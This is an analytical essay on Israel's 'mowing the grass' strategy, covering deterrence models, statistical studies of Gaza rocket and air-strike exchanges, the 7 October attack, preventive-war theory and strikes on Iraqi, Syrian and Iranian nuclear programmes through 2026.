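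The table shows that when building becomes more expensive, the group is strong more of the time. When building becomes cheaper, the group is strong less often, but only because the government attacks more. These results follow from the logic of the game, but the finding that changing the government's incentives has minimal effect depends on the parameters fitted to Gaza. In the simplified version, a 20 per cent rise in the attack cost reduces the share of high-capacity periods by more than a quarter.

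The prediction is that a policy such as the blockade, by making weapons more expensive to build, would leave Hamas well armed for longer. The interval after the 2014 war fits this prediction. Long-range rockets were harder to obtain, and the next main operation came only in 2021, well after Hamas had reportedly rearmed. But a government might tolerate a rearmed Hamas for many other reasons, including a belief that Hamas was deterred, and one interval is not enough to show which reason applied.

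A good fit would not show that the dilemma explains the cycles either, because other mechanisms also produce them. In Keohane and Zeckhauser's model the government attacks periodically without anyone randomising, and *Economics of Conflict and Terrorism* describes a dynamic game by Faria and Arce that also has cyclical attacks. To test the dilemma's prediction about how both sides would respond to a change in costs, researchers would need a change that happened for outside reasons, and would have to see whether the attacks became rarer. Statistical studies of Gaza mostly test instead whether militants attack less after Israel strikes.

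### Where the assumptions give way

Gibilisco's model assumes that the government can observe the group rebuilding its capacity. In Gaza, estimates of rocket numbers conflict, and tunnels are harder to count. In the simplified game, deterrence requires at least a 29 per cent chance per period that the group will lose its capacity. A government that detected a hidden arsenal in only one period out of five could not deter building, even if it attacked at every sighting, because the chance of loss would be at most 20 per cent per period.

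Groups also have reasons to hide their strength. In Ulrich Hendel's two-period game, the government infers a group's size from its first attacks and sets its counterterrorism spending accordingly, so a group that wants to grow does better by appearing weaker than it is. *Counterterrorism Policy in an Uncertain World*, which Tiberiu Dragu co-wrote, finds that a successful attack is more likely when the government expects a low-capacity group. Together, the two models describe a group that stays quiet to escape attention and then strikes an unprepared government. This resembles Hamas's conduct before October 2023 much more closely than a game of open building and attack does. Hiding also complicates the calibration, because a group that is rearming quietly looks weak when strength is judged by rockets fired.

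It is just as unsafe to assume that each side is a single, unified player. Gaza has several armed groups, and Hamas competes with Fatah, the rival Palestinian party, for public support. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Tug of War* (2025) models that competition using data on Palestinian opinion and finds that it affects the groups differently and can even discourage violence. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's *Effects of Defensive and Proactive Measures on Competition Between Terrorist Groups* (2021) examines how a government's own measures affect such a rivalry. A leader facing rivals may rebuild even if he expects to lose the weapons, because staying disarmed would drive recruits and donors to a competitor.

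Governments are not unitary either, and how easily they can launch an attack depends partly on politics at home and abroad. Keohane and Zeckhauser point out that al-Qaeda was presumably about as capable in April 2001 as in October, but invading Afghanistan was politically much easier after the September attacks. If so, a group can keep an attack on itself politically difficult by limiting its violence while it builds, since heavy violence would make the attack easier.

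Each attack in the game returns the group to the same starting point, as though it had learned nothing. RAND, in research for the US National Institute of Justice, treats learning as the way such groups become more effective and more dangerous. Lower building costs alone would be somewhat reassuring, since the table shows that at a cost of 1 the group is strong in just 11 per cent of periods. But experience also produces better weapons. If high capacity does 1.5 units of harm per period while the group still gains 1, the government has more reason to attack, so the group must build more often to keep it undecided. The chance of building doubles to 22 per cent, capacity is high in 36 per cent of periods, and attacks come every seven periods instead of every 11.5. The government is certain to strike only when one period's harm exceeds the cost of an attack, and deterrence is then the only equilibrium.

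A group can also change its methods. In Bueno de Mesquita (2017), *Rebel tactics*, rebel leaders choose among conventional fighting, which needs many supporters, irregular violence, which needs fewer, and giving up. A successful counterinsurgency can increase irregular violence by exposing the rebels' weakness and reducing the support that conventional fighting needs. A falling count of the old weapons would then look like success while the group was switching to other methods, much as Hamas did when it added a ground force to its rockets.

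Bueno de Mesquita also offers a different answer to Gibilisco's puzzle. Rebels who keep a campaign going can take advantage if conditions improve, so they may continue even when fighting isn't worthwhile in the short term, especially if the military situation is volatile. Fighting also destroys alternatives that people might have preferred, such as civilian work, which makes people easier to mobilise. For Gibilisco's group, building is equally hard after every attack, but in Bueno de Mesquita's account the attacks can make rebuilding easier.

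## What the Gaza record shows about deterrence between rounds

United Nations security staff in Gaza recorded the time of attacks by both sides to within five minutes, and economists have used their reports to see whether Israeli force reduced later attacks. Air strikes in reply to ordinary rocket fire do not seem to have reduced them. Violence fell after the large operations, but it is unclear for how long.

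### Routine retaliation

Abrahams and colleagues used the reports from June 2007 to the end of 2014, when militants fired 16,475 rockets and mortar rounds and Israel carried out 8,653 air strikes. Reprisals that could be linked to a particular attack nearly always came within two days, so they counted attacks as one episode until two days passed without any. This gave 312 episodes, more than half of them shorter than a day.

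Militants started 284 of the episodes. Israel did not retaliate in 183 of these, or 59 per cent of all episodes. When it did, the militants fired again in 81.2 per cent of cases. The median calm after an episode was 3.6 days if Israel had not retaliated, and 3.1 or 3.7 days if it had, depending on whether the militants had fired back.

The next episode was also more likely to become an extended exchange after a retaliation (39 or 53 per cent) than after none (21 per cent). This does not prove that retaliation made matters worse, because Israel chose which attacks to answer. It usually waited through several barrages before replying, and it was almost 37 percentage points more likely to reply if the opening fire included a Grad, a more accurate rocket with a longer range. Heavy attacks probably came in tense weeks, when more fighting was likely whatever Israel did. For the same reason, retaliation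 could have had a small benefit that does not show up in the averages.

Abrahams and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy achieved incomplete deterrence, limiting which rockets the militants used, which cities they aimed at and how intensely they fired. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that retaliation did not lengthen the calm. Israel answered heavy attacks more often than light ones, which gave militants a reason to keep their attacks light. But within an episode, they were more likely to fire Grads and other rockets after the first Israeli reply than before it. Their restraint is easier to see in the daily counts. On three days out of four they fired fewer than six projectiles although they held thousands, but a group saving its rockets for a war would have done the same.

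The study could not compare Israel's policy with one of never retaliating. The study's underlying model predicts that attacks would increase if Israel never retaliated, and the case for routine retaliation depends heavily on that prediction.

### Large operations and the Gazan response curve

Berman and colleagues extended the data to December 2017 and added shelling, ground incursions and small-arms fire. The introduction to their April 2024 draft gives 1,266 episodes, while its tables give 1,168. On average, an episode killed 0.9 Gazans and 0.02 Israelis. The share of episodes that militants opened falls from 91 per cent when only projectiles and air strikes are counted to 42 per cent when the other types of violence are included. About a third of the episodes in the broader data consisted of Israeli violence alone, mostly small-arms fire during incursions.

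To estimate each side's response curve, Berman and colleagues scored each attack by the casualties that its weapons usually cause, counting an injury as a fifth of a death. An Israeli air strike scored 0.217 and a Gazan rocket 0.013. The expected reply is the probability of replying multiplied by the damage of an average reply. Israel, for example, acted in a third of its turns and did an average of 0.47 units of damage in those turns, or about 0.16 per turn overall.

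Both curves slope upwards, so heavier attacks brought heavier expected replies. They cross once, at about 0.015 units of damage per turn to Israel and 0.15 to Gaza. Heavy exchanges tended to die down towards that level, and violence tended to return to it after a quiet spell. The simplest version of the model, in which each side reacts only to the other's last action, failed a statistical test. Militants responded about as strongly to Israel's second-to-last action as to its last, but allowing for this hardly moved the crossing point.

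The draft then compares the curves before and after the operations of 2008–09, 2012 and 2014, leaving out the violence during the operations. The Gazan curve was lower after each operation, meaning that militants did less damage in return for any given amount suffered. This shift was statistically significant in 2012 and 2014 but not in 2008–09. Israel's curve did not shift significantly. At the points where the new curves cross, Israel suffered significantly less violence than before. Gaza also suffered less, but not significantly.

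The draft does not quantify the size of the shift or give its duration, which matters most for a strategy meant to buy time. The longest calm in the 2007–14 data, two months without a rocket or an air strike, began on 23 December 2012, a month after that year's operation ended. The next war came about a year and a half later.

Simple counts show a large drop in fire from Gaza after Israeli operations, but they probably overstate the operations' effect. Abrahams and colleagues count 1,035 projectiles from Gaza in the 30 days before each of the three operations combined and 81 in the 30 days after, while Israeli air strikes fell from 182 to 42. In the broader data, Gazan attacks fell from 547 to 258, but Israeli attacks rose from 267 to 383. Israel launches these operations when violence is unusually high, so some decline would probably have followed anyway. The 2012 and 2014 operations also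 ended in ceasefire agreements, whose terms may have contributed to the decline.

Berman and colleagues call the shift deterrence by denial because they assume that losing munitions made attacks harder for the militants, though that effect is closer to incapacitation. The curves don't show whether the loss of munitions or fear of punishment caused the shift. Comparing the attacks of 2015 with those of 2016 and 2017, when the rocket stock had recovered according to one Israeli account, might help separate the two, but the draft treats the years after the 2014 war as a single period.

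The April draft also found that Iron Dome had not shifted the Gazan curve. This surprised the researchers, since a rocket that is likely to be intercepted should be less worth firing. In the December 2024 version, Berman and colleagues report instead that missile defence made the Gazan curve less aggressive. That version's abstract does not mention the major operations. Both versions cover the same years, so the Iron Dome result must depend on how the researchers analysed the data. The result for the operations may be just as sensitive to the method of analysis.

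### How both findings can hold

Routine retaliation was not followed by longer calm, but large operations could still have a real effect. The 2014 war removed about two-thirds of the militants' rocket stock, while an air strike on an empty training camp removes none of it. Militants who fire at Israel every week also know roughly what losses to expect from an ordinary reprisal and have already decided to accept them.

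The studies also measure different things. Abrahams and colleagues ask whether the days after a particular reprisal were quieter than the days after an unanswered attack. But militants may hold back their best rockets because they already expect Israel to answer heavy attacks, as it generally does, and one more reprisal would then change little. The benefit would come from the policy as a whole, and to detect it researchers would need a long period in which Israel stopped answering heavy attacks.

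### Why earlier studies found longer cycles

Earlier statistical work described violence in the conflict as leading to more violence for weeks. In 2008 David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman studied deaths in the second Palestinian uprising of 2000–05 and found that Israel retaliated but Palestinians did not. In 2010 Johannes Haushofer and colleagues included rocket fire as well and found that both sides retaliated.

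These studies used vector autoregression, which predicts each side's attacks on a given day from both sides' attacks on previous days, usually the last 14. It can also estimate how one extra attack would affect the following weeks. Abrahams and colleagues made similar calculations with their own data and found that Israeli air strikes appeared to stay above normal for roughly a month after a projectile attack, and Gazan fire for almost 50 days after an air strike. Yet three-quarters of the episodes in their data lasted less than four days.

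They then simulated a conflict in which long cycles were impossible. On any quiet day, militants had a 13.5 per cent chance of attacking. Israel had a 34.2 per cent chance of retaliating the next day, and if it did, militants had a 66.3 per cent chance of responding the day after that. The episode then ended. In 46 of 100 data sets generated this way, vector autoregression showed air strikes affecting Gazan fire two days later, although the simulation contained no such effect.

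*Timing is Everything* (Klinenberg, Berman and Klor, 2025) traces much of the problem to daily totals. Suppose militants fire a rocket in the afternoon, Israel strikes that evening and the militants answer after midnight. Daily data group the first two attacks together, so the third looks like a response to both. A bombardment lasting several days causes a similar error because the data record it as several actions. In Gaza, such long actions seem to matter more than deliberate delay. These errors can make a response look larger or smaller than it was, or even reverse its direction, so that a side whose replies calm the conflict appears to escalate it.

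In the Gaza data, violence lasted 0.4 days on average before at least one day of calm, but responses appeared to last 30 or 40 days under the standard method. When Klinenberg and colleagues simulated replies that depended only on the previous action and then totaled them by day, Israel's response still appeared to last more than ten days. Using daily totals can therefore produce much of the apparent cycle, though perhaps not all of it.

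The earlier studies may also have been partly right about their own period. Their data included the West Bank, where a suicide attack could take weeks to prepare, so slow reprisals were more plausible there than in rocket exchanges. The episode method cannot detect slow revenge, because it counts a reprisal after a two-day pause as the start of a new episode. But when Abrahams and colleagues repeated their analysis with pauses of seven and 14 days, militants still started and ended most episodes. If slow revenge drove the fighting, the side hit last, usually Israel, should usually have started the next episode.

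Abrahams and colleagues doubt that Israel would prevent much of the violence in Gaza by no longer retaliating, even if each attack causes weeks of further violence. They think new episodes come mainly from the blockade and from competition among Palestinian groups, neither of which would change if Israel stopped retaliating.

### The attack of 7 October 2023

The 1,266 episodes averaged 0.02 Israeli deaths each, or about 25 deaths in more than a decade, excluding the major operations. The Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people, most of them in a single day. The averages from between rounds did not indicate that an attack on this scale might occur.

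Several years before the attack, Kirchofer observed that the border was mostly quiet even though Hamas was well armed and still wanted to destroy Israel. He took this as a sign that Israel was managing the violence with considerable success. His description was accurate, but it would also fit an adversary that was waiting. The short operation of August 2022 was also easy to misread. Islamic Jihad fired on Israel while Hamas stayed out, and Israel's media celebrated the light casualties. JISS, an Israeli security think tank, pointed out that Islamic Jihad had still launched at least 1,175 rockets and mortar rounds, which did not suggest any loss of capability.

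Hamas's earlier restraint may have been genuine despite the attack. Berman and colleagues date the documented preparations to 2021, although a similar plan existed in 2014, and they assume that Hamas's responses in 2007–17 reflected its real interests. On that view, Hamas was partly deterred for years, then stopped being deterred, and its visible behaviour did not reveal the change. Even a perfect estimate of its response curve in 2017 would have told researchers nothing about its plans in 2023.

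Berman and colleagues had no corroborated evidence of why Hamas's leaders changed their minds. The leaders may have feared an agreement between Israel and Saudi Arabia that would favour their Palestinian rivals. They may also have expected huge casualties and judged them worthwhile, in which case the threat of another, larger round could no longer deter them. A third possibility is that they thought their tunnels and fighters would deter an Israeli invasion or protect them from one.

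Lieberman (2025), in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, argues that Israel has consistently failed to deter Hamas, and lists 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021 as earlier failures. Counting each new round as a failure is too strict a test of mowing the grass, because the strategy is designed for an adversary that will attack again. But it did fail by its own standard in 2023, when Israel did not strike before Hamas could do intolerable damage.

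Defenders of the strategy can blame its execution. Berman and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Israel had known of the attack plan for more than a year, and acting on that warning might have prevented the attack without a change in strategy. Still, the strategy requires officials to judge correctly in every lull how dangerous the adversary has become, and they cannot infer this from the quiet alone. One disaster is too few to estimate how often such disasters will happen, but this one killed more Israelis than all the earlier rounds in Gaza combined.

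### Adaptation from round to round

T. X. Hammes of the US National Defense University called the strategy a logical choice under earlier conditions in *Israel and the Demise of "Mowing the Grass"* (War on the Rocks, 2014), but expected Hamas's adaptation to undermine it. In *Rewind and Reconnoiter* (2023), he described the October attack as the next step in that adaptation. Hamas dug tunnels after Israel improved its defences above ground, then used more rockets when Israel attacked the tunnels. Iron Dome then stopped most of the rockets, and Hamas spent years preparing an attack that could defeat both Iron Dome and the new border wall.

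The actual order of events was less clear-cut, because Hamas developed rockets and tunnels at the same time, and Iron Dome was intercepting rockets in 2012, two years before Israel's main operation against the tunnels. But other accounts support the general pattern. According to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, an Israeli research institute, the Hamas leader Khaled Mashal described the tunnels as an innovation forced on the group by Israel's superior strength, and Hezbollah taught Hamas how to build them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Combat Performance of Hamas in the Gaza War of 2014* describes Hamas as a group that admits no mistakes in public but studies each battle internally and changes its methods accordingly.

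Some of these changes worked within weeks. According to *A Classical Analysis of the 2014 Israel-Hamas Conflict*, from the same centre, Israel hit 1,950 targets in the first phase of that war without reducing rocket fire, because Hamas had moved underground and sheltered among civilians. On 17 July, Hamas special forces entered Israel through a tunnel. In response, Israel built a 65-kilometre barrier, which *Adaptation and Response in the Hamas-Israel Conflict* describes as having a six-metre wall above ground, concrete below it and sensors to detect digging. The attackers in 2023 broke through the barrier above ground.

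Adaptation also makes the regrowth interval less useful to the striking side, because the next threat may come from a different capability than the one it destroyed. Israel could have counted every rocket correctly in 2023 and still been unprepared for an assault by thousands of men on foot, on motorcycles and in trucks.

Hammes's 2014 forecast was only partly right. He thought cheap, accurate drones would soon let Hamas attack soldiers, bases and parked aircraft instead of firing blindly at towns, and that Israel would then find heavy Palestinian civilian losses harder to justify. He acknowledged that Hamas might still choose civilian targets. In 2023 Hamas attacked military bases, but most of the people it killed were civilians.

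### The case for the least bad choice

Inbar (2016) called a modest, politically calibrated version of mowing the grass Israel's "only sensible option" because he still thought that force could not remove Hamas. He claimed only that the strategy would set Hamas back and strengthen deterrence for a limited time. His argument already allows for repeated rounds, so a critic has to name an alternative that would do better.

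Abrahams and colleagues, who have no stake in the doctrine, reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. They argue that to stop the rockets completely, Israel would have to occupy Gaza permanently or find another Palestinian authority to replace Hamas, with aims closer to Israel's. They considered occupation too great a burden and knew of no such authority. Berman and colleagues add that a large operation can be rational if it reduces violence for long enough, even when the adversary eventually recovers. The attempt to destroy Hamas after October 2023 has killed far more people than all the earlier rounds, without removing the movement from Gaza.

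This defence is strongest against proposals to use more force and weaker against political alternatives, which its proponents mostly dismiss without testing them. Abrahams and colleagues identify the blockade as one of the two main motives for attacks, and cite an estimate that it reduced the welfare of Gaza's residents by 14 to 27 per cent in 2007–10. Easing it might have reduced the motive to attack or helped Hamas to arm faster. The studies of rocket exchanges cannot show which, because the blockade remained in place throughout the years they cover.

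### Civilian deaths and the ethics of limited force

Palestinian civilians suffered most. The UN counted 70 per cent of the Palestinians who died in the 2014 war as civilians. Hammes, writing before the war ended, put the share between 50 and 82 per cent. The UN human rights office counted 101 civilians among the 168 Palestinians whom Israeli forces killed in the 2012 operation, and UN figures for 2021 show about 130 civilians among roughly 260 Palestinian dead. For 2008–09, a UN fact-finding mission cited non-governmental organisations' totals of about 1,400 dead. Israel disputes how many of the dead were civilians.

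Reiff links these deaths to what the scholar Yagil Levy calls the force/casualty trade-off. When a democratic public accepts the use of force but not military losses, the army protects its soldiers with heavier firepower, which shifts the risk to civilians on the other side. Levy calculated that there were six Palestinian civilian casualties for every Israeli soldier in the first Palestinian uprising, and 86 in the 2008–09 operation. For 2014, the UN's count of 1,489 civilian deaths and Hammes's figure of 64 dead soldiers give a ratio of about 23. That war was the deadliest for Gaza since Hamas took power, but the ratio fell because far more soldiers died in the ground fighting. The ratio measures how an army divides risk between its soldiers and foreign civilians, so it can fall even when the death toll is much higher.

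Philosophers disagree about which moral rules govern force of this kind. Traditional just war theory allows a state to go to war only if, among other conditions, it has a just cause, war is a last resort and the harm is proportionate. Michael Walzer, in the 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, proposed a separate theory for force short of war, which he called *jus ad vim*, the just use of force. His main example was the containment of Iraq between 1991 and 2003 with a no-fly zone and occasional air strikes. He thought such measures should have more permissive rules than war because they do less harm and may make a war unnecessary.

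Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun (2013) developed the idea in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim*, adding the condition that a state should use limited force only if it is unlikely to lead to war. Helen Frowe (2016) replied in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* that no separate theory is needed. She argues that force of any size must be necessary and proportionate, and that judgements of proportionality should already count the risk of escalation as a harm. For her, a small strike may be easier to justify than an invasion because the same rules are applied to a smaller harm.

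The Gaza operations fit poorly into Walzer's category of force short of war. A single air strike on a rocket crew belongs there, but the seven weeks of bombardment and ground fighting in 2014 were a war by any ordinary standard. Under either theory, "limited" describes Israel's aims, and Israel still owes the people it bombs a justification for harming them. Defenders of the operations answer that Hamas shares responsibility for civilian deaths when it fires from populated areas, and that Israel must also protect its own civilians. These arguments may justify force against an imminent launch, but Israel must still limit the harm, because civilians don't lose their protection when fighters hide among them.

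A government that expects to fight again every few years is choosing a whole series of operations, and should compare the deaths in that series with those under the alternatives. It should do this even if the deaths in each operation, judged separately, seem proportionate to the quiet it is expected to bring. Defenders can accept this and argue, as Inbar does, that the alternatives are worse, but they then have to show how much quiet the operations bring, which the response-curve study leaves open. This is harder to show for routine reprisals, since the calm after them lasted no longer than the calm after attacks that Israel ignored.

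## Repeated strikes on a state that is growing stronger

Israel was far stronger than Hamas at the start of every round in Gaza. But a state with its own factories and a nuclear programme may grow too strong for its opponent to dare attack it, which gives the opponent a reason to attack while it still can. A preventive strike is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, rather than to stop an imminent attack. In *Preventive War*, Levy sums up the reasoning as "better now than later".

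### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War harms both sides, so there should usually be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains how a commitment problem can still keep two well-informed states from reaching one. A rising state can promise to make only modest demands once it is strong, but it will then be able to demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to the promise.

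Suppose two states are dividing the income from an oilfield, which is worth 1 a year. Each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so owning the whole field for ever is worth 10. A war costs each side 2 and gives the winner the whole field. The rising state would have a 50 per cent chance of winning today and a 60 per cent chance from next year on.

The established state can expect 5 − 2 = 3 if it attacks now, but only 4 − 2 = 2 if it waits and fights next year. From next year on, the rising state can therefore take 0.8 of each year's income and leave 0.2, which is worth exactly 2 over time. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's income, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the established state, so it attacks. Each side can then expect 3, although a permanent equal split would have given each 5.

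In Fearon's general version, the established state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the established state's cost of war and δ is the weight it gives to next year's income. In the example the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.02.

In this model, the established state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, though it does not expect a later attack. Both states agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives, so better intelligence would not help. A rising state can sometimes escape the problem by giving up part of what is making it stronger.

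In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a bargaining game of this kind in a laboratory. The players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could bind itself.

### How limited strikes could prevent a larger war

If the rising state cannot commit itself to restraint, its opponent can try to make the shift in power smaller. Peter Schram uses the term "hassling" for low-level operations that weaken a rising state without open war, such as air strikes, sabotage or aid to rebels. In *Hassling* (2021), he argues that these operations can prevent a war by slowing the rise enough for the established state to accept it, although officials and scholars often call them destabilising because they can escalate.

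Suppose that an operation costing 0.1 holds the rising state's later chance of victory at 55 per cent instead of 60. A war next year would then be worth 2.5 to the established state, so the rising state would have to leave it that much to avoid one. Hassling and waiting is worth up to 1 − 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.15 to the established state, compared with 3 from war now. The rising state can therefore keep 0.15 of the first year's income without provoking a war. It ends up with 6.9, less whatever the operation destroyed, instead of the 3 it would get from war.

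This assumes that one operation weakens the rising state permanently. If its growth resumes whenever the operations stop, the established state must spend 0.1 every year. The rising state then has to leave it 0.35 of each later year's income instead of 0.25, because otherwise the established state would do better by going to war. The rising state still does much better than in a war, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. But it would last only while the operations continue and cost no more than they did at first.

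Schram's three cases are Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007, American involvement in Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The last two look worse in hindsight, because the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and Russia launched a full invasion of Ukraine the year after the article came out. Hassling may have postponed those wars by years, but it did not prevent them.

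In other models, limited operations might keep the peace for different reasons. *Hassling as Money Burning* argues that if skirmishing would continue even after a large war, victory is worth less, so the established state is less tempted to seek it. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, find that a rising state with modest aims can prove that they are modest by holding back, provided its opponent can respond in some way short of war.

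### Why being better at limited strikes can backfire

*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) adds to the model that a rising state can observe what its opponent is good at and change its plans. The rising state decides how much to invest in its future strength without knowing exactly how well the established state can hassle. Investing more is riskier because an established state that is bad at hassling may have to go to war to stop the rise.

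This uncertainty can benefit a state that hassles well, because its rival holds back to avoid provoking a war. If the state visibly gets better at hassling, the rival may expect an air strike rather than an invasion and invest more, an effect Schram calls predictability. The improvement may also make a large investment so attractive that the rival accepts some risk of war, which he calls emboldening. The table shows the results of his two numerical examples, in which the disputed asset is worth 1 and a war would leave the established state with 0.4.

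| Example | Hassling capabilities | Rising state's investment | Chance of war | Payoff to an established state that hassles well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Original | 0.625 | 0% | 0.525 |
| Predictability | Improved | 0.700 | 0% | 0.475 |
| Emboldening | Original | 0.625 | 0% | 0.450 |
| Emboldening | Improved | 0.825 | 20% | 0.400 |

An established state that is bad at hassling gets 0.4 in every row, so the improvement helps neither kind of state in these examples. The result depends on the numbers chosen, and Schram does not claim that better capabilities always backfire.

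His main historical case is Iraq. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days because Iraq had turned away weapons inspectors. Saddam Hussein then kept the inspectors out for nearly four more years. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike and that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. In a recorded conversation before the invasion, an adviser predicted that the Americans would use air strikes instead of troops because of their experience in Somalia.

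Schram infers that American skill at limited strikes led Saddam to take a risk that ended in an invasion. The recording is better evidence for this than an interview given in captivity, but neither shows what Saddam would have done if the United States had been worse at bombing, which Schram acknowledges nobody can know.

### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it kept pursuing nuclear weapons.

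Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, the nuclear complex that housed the reactor.

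Defenders of the Osirak raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons plutonium, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried. If they are right, the raid may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped Iraq's later nuclear weapons programme. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses Osirak as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which an operation succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long term.

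The Syrian case is more favourable to the strategy. In 2007 Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Syria is not known to have started another. It had far less nuclear expertise of its own than Iraq, and a civil war began four years later.

The target's ability to rebuild probably explains much of the difference. Levy warns that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the benefit may be too brief to justify the risk. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly argues that precise attacks may halt a programme temporarily, but states with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond in ways that make proliferation more likely. An attack can also push the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, notes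 that such attacks are relatively rare, so any general rule is based on few cases.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

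Experts disagree about how long this delayed Iran. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that internal Obama administration estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that other experts were sceptical because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. In the RUSI Journal in 2013, Ivanka Barzashka questioned whether the worm had caused any serious delay.

At the illustrative growth rate of 40 per cent a year, Iran would have needed only about four months to replace a ninth of its centrifuges. A delay of 18 months would therefore have to come mostly from other effects, such as the time engineers spent looking for the fault. That kind of delay is hard to cause twice because, as Schram notes of cyberweapons generally, the target can fix the flaw once it detects the attack, so the next operation needs a new flaw to exploit.

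### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and missile forces on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting lasted 12 days.

Officials immediately disagreed about the damage. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. In early July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years, probably closer to two, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission had earlier said many years. These estimates partly measure different things, since Iran could run a few centrifuges long before it restored its whole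 programme.

The bombed plants have recovered more slowly than the lowest estimates implied. Grossi told the UN Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no repair or rebuilding at any damaged facility since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). But Iran has not let inspectors into those sites during that time, and it may have decided to work elsewhere.

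The agency has also lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it estimates would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Iran has told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has visited. According to a confidential report of 13 November 2026, described in JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

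The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and beginning a much longer conflict. Press accounts differ on how the attack affected the nuclear programme. La Nouvelle Tribune reports new strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, while JNS mentions only the 2025 strikes on the three sites that inspectors cannot reach.

Iran responded by restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. The United States began blockading Iranian ports in April. The two sides agreed a ceasefire that month and a memorandum of understanding in June, but the memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). In late June the United States accused Iran of attacking a cargo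 ship and struck Iran, and Iran attacked American sites in the Gulf, according to a caption in Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). Washington had briefly lifted the blockade but resumed it on 14 July.

By early December 2026 each side was trying to outlast the other. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that American forces had redirected 163 vessels and that oil prices were well over 30 per cent above their pre-war level. British naval monitors counted at least 17 attacks on ships in November. Iranian consumer prices in October were 89 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026). Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, Iran's chief negotiator, said his country could not accept this state of "no war, no peace" indefinitely.

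Limited attacks have continued alongside the blockade. On 17 November American aircraft hit a missile launch site on Iran's Qeshm Island, and Iran launched drones at Bahrain, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Another large round remains possible. In early November President Trump called renewed American attacks "highly unlikely" if talks made progress, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). But on 4 December he said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

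### Yacoubian's case against periodic strikes

Trump raised the possibility of returning for "spot hits" on Iran after an American withdrawal. In *Why “Mowing the Grass” Won’t Work in Iran*, written during the war for the American think tank CSIS, its Middle East programme director Mona Yacoubian argues that such a policy would not contain Iran and would leave the region permanently unstable.

She points out that Inbar and Shamir themselves set Iran aside as a case that "requires separate treatment" because of its nuclear ambitions. Iran has more than 90 million people and a large territory, and she thinks destroying all its drones and missiles would be virtually impossible.

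The remaining weapons would be enough to close the Strait of Hormuz or attack Gulf airports and energy plants. Iran adapted this method from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had disrupted Red Sea shipping. A few drones or mines can keep tankers away, so destroying most of an arsenal doesn't remove most of the threat to trade. Rocket stocks in Gaza were different because Israel could intercept most of what Hamas fired.

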